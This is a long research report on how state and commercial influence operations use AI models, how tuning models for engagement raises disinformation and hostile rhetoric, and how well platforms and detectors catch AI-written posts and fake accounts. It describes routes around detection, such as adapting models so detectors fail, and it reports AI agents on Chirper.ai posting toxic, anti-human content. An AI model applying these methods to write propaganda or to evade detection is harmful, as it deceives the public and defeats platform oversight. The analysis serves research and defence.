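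A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, shows that even a large organisation may reach only a small audience. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign. One idea was to pose as foreign residents and send politicians complaints about Takaichi's position on immigrants. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

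The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the organisation's own computers. But the tweets that OpenAI found typically had no engagement, the YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the campaign's most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI may have found only what was left.

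OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other Chinese campaigns. One includes the most direct attack on a religious group in OpenAI's 2026 cases. Its operators asked for large batches of short Chinese-language comments, some of which repeated anti-Jewish tropes, such as the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". The other blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Most of the posts OpenAI found from the two campaigns drew little or no engagement. OpenAI depends on data centres and was a target of related accounts, so it has an interest in showing that some of the criticism is foreign propaganda. But it gave both campaigns the lowest possible grade, which makes exaggeration less of a worry.

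### The operation that spread furthest

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported the company's first Category 5 operation in October. The Russians behind it told their superiors that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, so many Poles revile him. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that Bandera's supporters be barred from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

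This is a clear example of an operation feeding hostility between two nations, but AI may have contributed little to it. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Much of the research their fake think tank published came from people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

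The August case was similar. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Few people viewed the posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere.

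*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people in Taiwan and India who make or counter political content. It similarly found that AI makes the work more efficient, an ordinary benefit that concern about deceptive deepfakes has overshadowed. The Russians who had ChatGPT write their reports saved time in much the same way as any office worker, and any effect on the public depends on how they used that time.

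### What AI companies can't see

OpenAI can describe what people do with ChatGPT, but an operator who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no record with any AI company. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and the posts OpenAI found did not seem to come from its own models. *Propaganda Forensics* traced texts from a real campaign to downloadable Llama models. The companies' reports are therefore a poor guide to how much propaganda AI produces overall.

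Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also selects its cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and presents as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift," or how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, considering speed, scale and depth. This is close to marginal risk and more useful than counting AI-written posts, but outsiders can't easily check the estimate of what would have happened without AI.

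Nine of Anthropic's cases were influence operations. They came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then used them to push the same political view for a week. Other operations had less to do with social media. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles in bulk.

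These reports cover only operations that were detected, and it is hard to say which way that distorts the picture. Careless operators are easier to catch. DC Weekly published the model's stray remarks, and the Russians in Latin America described their work in detail to an American company. More careful operators may be doing better unnoticed. But success also attracts investigators, and a campaign may go undetected because nobody reads it. Operators' own accounts tend to overstate their influence. The Russians took credit for events they had not caused, which is a good reason to distrust any claim of influence in a report to a superior.

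The known cases also depend on who investigates. American companies and journalists have mostly published cases from Russia, China and Iran. But *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) found that the United States has also shown interest in using AI-generated propaganda overseas, and none of the cases described here is an American government operation. American agencies have also reduced their efforts to find foreign campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that shared information about such campaigns with companies.

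Warnings before an election can also go beyond the available evidence. Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quoted officials and researchers who feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan propaganda against the vote. It was not clear at the time whether those governments were doing so.

### More posts

Volume is the best-measured gain, because DC Weekly's output can be compared before and after it adopted a generative model, but it may also be the least valuable gain for a government. At its height around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two and a half pieces per person a week,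 far below the hourly quotas that Musser found for such work, so the count probably leaves out much of what they wrote. The agency's content still reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. The Vietnamese network that Lavigne and colleagues studied published nearly four times as many posts in one day as the agency's weekly figure, but there is no sign that it had a comparable political impact.

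AI has not removed the need for staff either. The Chinese organisation behind the Takaichi campaign still employed hundreds of people, if its reports are accurate. The instructions for the Argentine campaign were to post 20 times a day from each fake account. A model can write those posts in minutes, but people still have to run the accounts, which platforms keep removing and hardly anyone follows.

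Smaller organisations may gain more from being able to produce content cheaply in large volumes. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns. This would increase the number of operations even if each one remained obscure.

### Better English, and other languages

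The most important gain has probably been fluency in foreign languages. In the Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October, the operators published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets carried the work, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operation also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

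Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such convincing English a few years ago. His explanation is plausible, because an editor can reject a clumsy article, whereas a comment needs nobody's approval. Still, nobody has compared the acceptance rate with that of articles written without AI, and some of the outlets may not have been hard to get into. One was Daily Kos, where anybody can post in the community section without review. Fluency may also matter in small communities with their own slang. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from the McCourt School of Public Policy, points out that older fake accounts often misused such slang.

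Many operators still don't use generative models to make their writing fluent. An article on the Burke Institute's website called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. A Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The same operators were using ChatGPT for other tasks, but someone had apparently written or translated these texts without it.

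### Less obvious copying

Influence operations have long had many accounts post the same message, because repetition makes a claim seem more believable and a topic seem more popular. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls these CopyPasta campaigns. But identical wording makes the accounts easy to link to each other, and operators can avoid this by using a model to reword the message for each account.

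After DC Weekly's switch, searching for one of its sentences no longer led to the original article, so ordinary readers were less likely to discover the copying. But researchers could still match most of the stories to their originals because the pictures and quotations were the same. On TikTok, the fake Trump supporters had different faces, but clusters of their accounts shared identical captions and sound effects, which showed that they were linked.

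Varied comments can also create the appearance of public anger. In a Chinese operation OpenAI named Sneer Review, operators generated comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. They then generated an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). Identical comments would have made that claim less convincing. There are no good figures on whether accounts with varied wording last longer or win more real followers than accounts that repeat the same text.

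### Faster posts and automatic replies

There is little evidence that AI helps operations respond faster to news events. DC Weekly published its AI-rewritten stories on the same day as the originals. This was faster than translating or rewriting them by hand would have been, but the site had previously copied stories without rewriting them, which takes no longer than rewriting them with AI. AI could save much more time for an operation that wants to publish original commentary in a foreign language within an hour of an event. Measuring the gain would require posting times from before and after a campaign adopted AI, which none of the cases above provides.

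Generative models have made it possible to automate replies to strangers' comments, which copied text can't sensibly answer. In 2025, Anthropic found a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for political clients. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts in several countries and languages, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The service also used Claude to decide how the accounts should engage with other people. Schroeder and colleagues expect future networks of AI agents to do this with much less supervision.

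Some of the replies in OpenAI's cases have so far been little more than advertisements. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to answer posts by real Substack users, and the answers usually asked them to follow the institute. In Argentina, most of the comments appeared under articles the operation had generated itself, so the fake accounts were largely interacting with one another.

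## Does AI-written hostility draw more engagement than human-written hostility?

AI-written posts seem to draw about as much engagement as similar posts by people. The differences researchers have measured come mostly from length and format. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary posts, not hostile ones. An operator can also train a model on an audience's reactions. In simulations, this made the model's posts more popular and its political messages more aggressive.

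Most of this evidence is about engagement, such as liking or sharing a post, rather than persuasion, which means changing people's opinions. It therefore matters more to the owner of Millbrook Voices than to an influence operation.

### How a model learns what an audience likes

An operator tunes a model to an audience by having it write several versions of a post, seeing which one people prefer, and training the model to write more like that one. The owner of Millbrook Voices does a crude version of this by hand when he copies his most successful posts.

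*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) automated the process with simulated readers. It used two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one task, the model wrote social media posts about news articles, with instructions to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

The model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles, with some reasoning before each post. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 readers with different personalities, not all of them realistic (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each reader wrote some thoughts about the two posts and chose one to like.

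El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the post that lost the vote and trained the model on the winner, including the reasoning that led to it. Training minimized this quantity:

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

Here, a is the article, m_y is the winning post with its reasoning, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a model with parameters θ would write m_y after reading a. E is the average over all articles. The quantity gets smaller as the winning posts become more probable, so minimizing it trains the model to write more like them.

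The second method, text feedback, also used the readers' comments:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The new term is a sum over the 20 readers. It rewards the model for predicting tᵢ, reader i's thoughts on the two posts, m₁ and m₂. El and Zou set the term's weight, λ, to 1. A reader's thoughts can show which part of the chosen post they liked, while a vote shows only which post they chose.

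Neither formula accounts for accuracy or civility. The only safeguard was an instruction to stay faithful to the facts, and the training included no check that the model followed it.

One training run took an hour or two on a single high-end graphics processor, which a one-person business could probably afford. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI rejected the job with election messages but accepted the one with social media posts.

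### What the trained models wrote

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new articles. The excess win rate in the table is the percentage of contests the trained model won, minus 50. The table also covers a second task, in which the models wrote campaign statements for real congressional candidates and the simulated readers voted.

| Model and training | Social media: excess win rate | Social media: posts with "disinformation" | Elections: excess win rate | Elections: statements with populist rhetoric |
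|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | – | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.4 | 3.97% | +2.4 | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 4.79% | +3.0 | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | – | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.8 | 6.64% | +4.2 | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 5.53% | +4.9 | 24.97% |

With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests. The paper's abstract calls this a 7.5% engagement boost, but that does not mean a post would get 7.5% more likes on a real platform, where it competes with hundreds of others and readers can ignore them all.

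Here, a post counted as "disinformation" if another model, GPT-4o, found numbers or other quantitative claims in it that were not in the article. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing of Shia Hazaras in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. The check would miss an invented quotation, and it does not measure hostility.

By this measure, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama's fell. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time the untrained Qwen scored 2.70% and the untrained Llama 5.86%. Scores can therefore shift by a percentage point or two without any training, which makes Llama's fall hard to interpret. With the second audience, text feedback again raised Qwen's disinformation, to 4.79%, but rejection fine-tuning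 slightly reduced it.

The rise in populist rhetoric is smaller but more consistent, appearing with both models, both training methods and both audiences. El and Zou checked for charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which doesn't necessarily attack anyone. But in the example they print, training clearly moved the text towards out-group animosity. The untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained models had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou did not count how often training added attacks like this.

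The abstract also makes the trade-off between votes and harm look simpler than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain was Llama's, and the Qwen model with 12.5% more populist rhetoric gained 2.4 points.

### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people, but only for selling products. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained version. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than it appears.

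Success with product descriptions may not carry over to politics. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used a language model to make partisan news less biased, then compared the reactions of real and simulated partisans. In the first experiment, which changed only surface wording, the simulated readers responded strongly but the real ones did not respond. The gap narrowed on some measures in a second experiment with more substantial changes. A model trained on simulated Republicans might therefore learn techniques that work only on other models.

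An operator with a large page doesn't need simulated readers, because the platform already reports how real people react to each post. But real feedback is noisier. A post may do well because of its subject, its timing or luck, so an operator would need many posts to learn which wording works. Producing that many is easier when each post is cheap.

### Are AI-written comments politer?

Developers train most commercial models to be polite, which could make AI-written political posts less hostile than human ones. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. The study used 6.9 million posts and comments from 334,002 people and compared the change in comments after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with the change at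 the same time a year earlier.

After the release, left-leaning users' comments moved further left and right-leaning users' comments further right, by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scale is based on phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, and hostility by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, both declines of about 1%. Wang and colleagues describe the fall in toxicity as enough to move a typical comment to the least toxic fifth, but this is mainly because most comments have similar scores.

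ChatGPT may not have caused even this small decline. The three months before its release included the 2022 midterm campaign, and people would probably have calmed down after the election anyway. The comparison year had no midterms. Wang and colleagues tested other start dates to rule out such explanations, but the tests they describe concern political slant, not hostility.

Wang and colleagues also could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they labelled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that a detector rated least likely to be human. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, though most of the study period came before ChatGPT existed. Hostility also fell in the comments labelled as human, and it fell more among frequent commenters, whose writing showed fewer signs of AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments encouraged people to be politer, but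 the same pattern would appear if ChatGPT had nothing to do with the decline.

Their finding about agreement may matter more for divisive pages. Comments labelled as AI-assisted moved more than other comments towards the position of whatever they were answering. Such a reply to a post that blames Democrats for closing a library would tend to agree, and it could increase the post's engagement even if its language were civil.

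The study does not test whether a model stays polite when a user tells it not to. Its data come from the first three months after ChatGPT's release, when many users were probably just trying it out. Models have slanted articles on request for DC Weekly and repeated anti-Jewish tropes for a Chinese campaign, which suggests that politeness is only a default.

### Posts in real feeds

The largest comparison of AI and human writing in a real feed comes from LinkedIn, which few people use to insult the other political party. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score 995,629 posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them. Co-author Steve Rathje also led the study of out-group animosity on Facebook and Twitter.

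Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same person, so a popular author's following could not explain the results. A post that scored 0.1 higher for AI got 1.5% more reactions and comments. AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, and these two features, which a human writer could easily copy, accounted for about 94% of the association. AI-assisted posts also asked readers more often to comment, share or follow. When the researchers held these and other features constant, AI made no detectable difference to total engagement, although a small increase in comments remained.

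Wu and colleagues also followed authors over time. Those who came to rely more on AI got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period and posted 10.7% more often. But authors who came to rely less on AI also posted 4.5% more often, so AI was not the only reason people wrote more. People may also use AI on the posts they care about most, which might have done well without it.

These results provide little evidence about hostility. The people who used the most AI wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for those who used the least. Positive posts did better than negative ones on LinkedIn, whereas attacks on the other party drew extra shares on Facebook and Twitter. The study also left out posts of fewer than 50 words, which are too short for the detector, and many attacks are that short.

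Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Meme Is the Message*, studied more political material. They collected 239,526 Instagram images about the American election between April and August 2024, then used one AI tool to identify memes and another to identify AI-generated images. About 15% of the memes were AI-generated.

Memes got more likes and comments than other images, by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations after accounting for the number of followers. AI-generated images that were not memes got fewer. AI-generated memes got more than the sum of those two effects would predict, but they did not necessarily get more than ordinary memes, because the extra engagement may only have offset the lower engagement associated with AI images. Hand checks found the labels 85–92% accurate, and because only about 5% of images were labeled as AI-generated, many of those labels could be wrong.

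Chang and colleagues propose that people like political images that someone has fitted to a familiar joke or format. If so, an operator who posts whatever the image model produces will get less engagement than one who chooses a good caption. The Sri Lankan network's popular picture of soldiers at Dover, for example, came with a question for readers.

On the Republican side, AI content was more common in posts attacking Democrats (15.5%) than in posts supporting Republicans (11%). On the Democratic side, it was slightly more common in supportive posts (16%) than in attacks (14%). But the engagement figures don't separate attacks from support, so they can't show whether AI-made attacks drew more engagement than other attacks.

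### A social network without people

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about a year of activity by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, where every user is an AI agent that chooses when to post, like, reply or follow. Of these agents, 31% had posted something toxic at least once. Humans, an out-group for the agents, were one of the most common subjects of toxic posts, with the hashtag #KillAllHumans.

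Among agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more engagement (likes, views and comments) on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. An operator who runs many accounts and keeps the successful ones would care more about that 20% than about the typical agent.

Agents that had posted something toxic also got more engagement overall than agents that never had. This may be because agents that post more have more chances both to attract followers and to write something toxic. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, and it can't show whether this explanation is right.

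No people read the posts, so the results show only what draws engagement from other language models. They matter for a platform used by people mainly if many of its accounts are automated, because those accounts could supply some of the early reactions that lead a ranking system to show a post to people.

### What happens when readers know

People often engage less with a post when they are told that AI made it. The comparisons above don't depend on such disclosure. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) examined engagement with 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content, and also ran eight experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement in both the TikTok data and the experiments.

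The reason was that people felt less connected to the creator, partly because the creator seemed to have made less effort. It was not that they thought the content was bad or disliked AI in general. Labels that suggested more effort had a smaller effect. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports similar results from Copenhagen Business School, where researchers found the largest drop for emotional content.

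Other studies have found no such drop. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a test of ten label designs. All ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed engagement. Research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also found that a plain statement of AI origin had little effect on people's intention to engage, while warnings that a post might mislead did more to discourage sharing. People may act differently on TikTok than they say they would in a survey, which could explain part of the disagreement.

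*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) used real TikTok posts and found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content. But the labelled and unlabelled posts were different videos, and creators who label their work may also make better ones, which could hide an effect of the label. In the paper's two samples, 58% and 41% of the AI content had no label, so many viewers were not told that it was AI-generated.

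The effect of an AI label on hostile posts may depend on who seems to be speaking. If Carney and colleagues are right about personal connection, a label should reduce engagement more for a fake young Trump supporter than for an anonymous page such as Millbrook Voices, whose readers have no creator to feel close to. A label may do even less when people already suspect that a post is fake and like it anyway, as the BBC found with one viewer of an anti-immigration video.

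Labels on some AI images can also make unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, as Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* when they showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts. The increase was about a fifth as large as the drop a label caused in the apparent authenticity of its own image. On a platform that labels only some AI pictures, the imaginary girl outside the library might therefore look a little more real without a label than she would if no pictures were labelled.

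### Persuasion is a separate matter

The evidence that AI text can persuade is older and stronger than the evidence that it attracts attention. In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues reported that articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda. The later test of DC Weekly's articles also found little difference between copied and AI-written ones. Models have improved since. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and others whose title says that AI "out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue".

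A dialogue is very different from a post, because the model can respond to each person's objections and the person has agreed to keep talking. Participants in the propaganda experiments read whole articles, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook might look at the library post for only five seconds.

A post can also make people dislike a group more without convincing them of anything new. The woman in Millbrook, for example, may already know how the council voted.

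Training a model for likes may make it less persuasive. People tend to like posts they already agree with, so the versions that get the most likes will often be those that please existing supporters. That is profitable for Millbrook Voices, but an influence operation that wanted to change minds would have to train on a different signal, such as how readers' opinions change after reading a post, which platforms do not report.

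## Can platforms detect this content and stop paying for it?

Platforms can often find fake accounts and can stop paying them, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether AI wrote a single short post. Detection also helps only if the platform has a rule against the content it detects, and platforms usually have no rule against ordinary political hostility.

The library post from Millbrook Voices is AI-generated and hostile to Democrats, and it may come from an inauthentic account, but it does not break Facebook's rule against hateful conduct. Platforms need a different method to check each of these points and can't infer any one of them from the others.

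A platform can look for AI-made content with a classifier, which is software that learns from examples of human and machine writing and then scores new text. It can also check the content's provenance by looking for a watermark or signed metadata. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI tool puts into words, pixels or sound, and signed metadata is a tamper-evident record attached to a file. Either one is strong evidence that a machine made the content, but the absence of both proves little because some tools add no mark and ordinary copying and editing can remove one.

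Platforms look for inauthentic accounts by examining their behaviour and connections. Such accounts may publish the same caption within minutes of each other, follow the same obscure pages, or claim to be in Yorkshire while someone runs them from Sri Lanka. These signals work equally well whether people or AI write the posts.

Platforms detect hate speech with classifiers and human reviewers, who apply a written definition. Hostility that falls short of hate speech has no such definition, but a language model can score it, as one did in a study by Piccardi and colleagues. Someone then has to choose a cut-off score, and the library post might fall below it.

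### Recognising AI writing

Detectors have become very good at identifying long AI-generated texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 36,427 documents, including essays, news articles, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully AI-generated documents. So did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that was only asked, in a prompt, who wrote the text. Of 9,687 English documents known to be written by humans, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the results are at least as favorable to its competitors. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with a general-purpose OpenAI model and $376 with Pangram.

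However, the average document had 751 words, while the library caption has 24. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on 12,000 short texts based on social media posts about nine disasters. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model scored between 0.40 and 0.52. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human posts, the best of them caught 3.6% of the AI posts, which is less than flagging 5% of posts at random would have caught.

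Some of this failure may be due to the detectors' language models, which were far smaller than the ones that did well on long documents. But short texts also contain less evidence. In 7% of the sets of matching posts, the AI's version was identical to a proofread human post, so no method based on text alone could have told them apart.

Detectors identify AI-generated social media messages much better when they are trained on such messages. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to distinguish the imitations from those users' real messages. Their best detectors reached an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on messages of more than 150. Existing detectors scored only 0.58 to 0.63 on the shortest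 messages. On tweets from real AI-run accounts, however, the team's best detector scored only 0.72.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, trained a detector on tweets by GPT-4o, and it identified other tweets by the same model with 99.9% accuracy. After they adapted the model to write more like ordinary Twitter users, a detector trained on the adapted model's output was 71.6% accurate. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector without such training, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%. Human readers did little better, at 54%. Such drops in detector accuracy are typical of this research, so an accuracy figure for short posts means little unless it comes with details of who or what wrote the posts and what the detector was trained on.

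A detector can also score well by learning superficial differences between sets of posts. After Zhou and Zhan trained a detector on disaster posts, its AUC rose to 0.82. But a much simpler classifier using only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, scored 0.78 on a similar comparison. When the researchers evened out those features between the two sets of posts, the trained detector's score on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. It had mostly learned surface differences, which may change in an operator's later posts.

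### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong about half of the posts it flags if few posts are AI-made. The share of flags that are right is

share right = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

where t is the share of AI posts that the detector catches, f is the share of human posts it flags by mistake, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all posts that are AI-made. The table applies this to 10,000 posts.

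| AI posts caught | Human posts flagged | Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 97% | 0.5% | 1% | 97 | 50 | 66% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 1% | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The top two rows use the same detector. At a base rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 human posts, or 99, slightly more than the 95 AI posts it catches.

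The bottom row uses the results of Desai and colleagues for long documents, where the problem nearly disappears. But they also found that Gemini flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, which gives the 66% in the third row. Some of those articles may have been AI-written. For Reddit posts cut to 300 words, a false alarm rate of about 1% is realistic. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that a detector flagged 1.2% of posts by general Reddit users and 1.7% of posts by people who were probably autistic, so the second group faces about 40% more false accusations.

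In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but caught only 71% of AI-generated text in languages other than English. A platform that relied on it would miss a larger share of AI-generated posts in other languages than in English.

A post correctly flagged as AI-generated may be harmless. The LinkedIn users who polish their posts with AI are doing nothing wrong, and neither is a migrant who has a chatbot correct a complaint to the council. Dawkins and colleagues make the same point about people writing in a second language. They argue that detection should look for a specific harm, such as fake grassroots support, and treat the AI flag as one piece of evidence. A platform that took down every flagged post would remove harmless material such as kitten pictures and would still miss attacks written by people.

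### Judging accounts instead of posts

Platforms pay and ban accounts, which may have hundreds of posts, so they rarely have to decide from a single post. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged their detector's scores over all of an account's messages, its AUC on the real Twitter bots rose from 0.72 to 0.99. Averaging over twenty messages per account was enough to reach about 0.97.

Those bots were unusually easy to detect, because researchers had originally found them through posts that revealed they were bots, and the models behind them are now several years old. The team also warns against using its detectors for automatic bans. Still, a platform deciding whether to pay someone has far more evidence than a reader looking at one caption.

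The best independent test of how well platforms find fake accounts comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms in late 2025, published 126 non-political posts, and paid ten commercial sellers for fake engagement. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 accounts. The researchers give €252 as both the price of this engagement and the total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The table shows what the platforms had removed when the researchers checked again.

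| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in the previous round, but buyers had already received much of the benefit. Sellers delivered about three-quarters of the engagement within three days, and most of a post's readers have probably seen it long before four weeks have passed. Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte also left likes and comments in place after deleting the accounts that made them.

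Platforms removed surprisingly few of the fake accounts that researchers reported to them. Facebook removed the largest share, nearly a quarter, while X removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from the sample of posts that the researchers sent it but left it on the other posts.

The test covers bought likes, which matter less for Millbrook Voices than for a new page. They may help a post get started, but the Sri Lankan and Vietnamese networks had real followers who shared their posts without being paid. The posts in the test were also harmless and non-political, so the results don't show how platforms treat hostile posts.

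Fake accounts may also be getting harder to detect from their connections. Older bots mostly interacted with one another, which made them stand out as a cluster. Cyabra, a company that sells detection services, did an analysis for the same report and found newer accounts writing comments that fit the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers. It classed 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland as inauthentic. Cyabra benefits if the threat looks sophisticated, and it did not publish an error rate with that figure.

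### Who finds the networks

Journalists and researchers exposed all the commercial networks described earlier, from Cambodia to Caleb Chan's YouTube channels. The platforms acted afterwards, if at all.

YouTube's response to Chan's "ghost creators" is the clearest example. *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Semafor, 2026) reports that YouTube terminated 20 channels within days of Tani's Semafor investigation. Semafor had named 13 of them, and YouTube found the other seven itself. YouTube had also removed several channels after an earlier Semafor story in August.

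The channels were poorly hidden. TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that every presenter used the same ominous piano music and that two of the channels shared 304 segments of script. TNW argues that YouTube's detectors missed the network because they look for synthetic video and the actors were real. This is plausible, although YouTube has not explained the failure. Comparing the scripts would have been enough to connect the channels, whether the presenters were real or synthetic.

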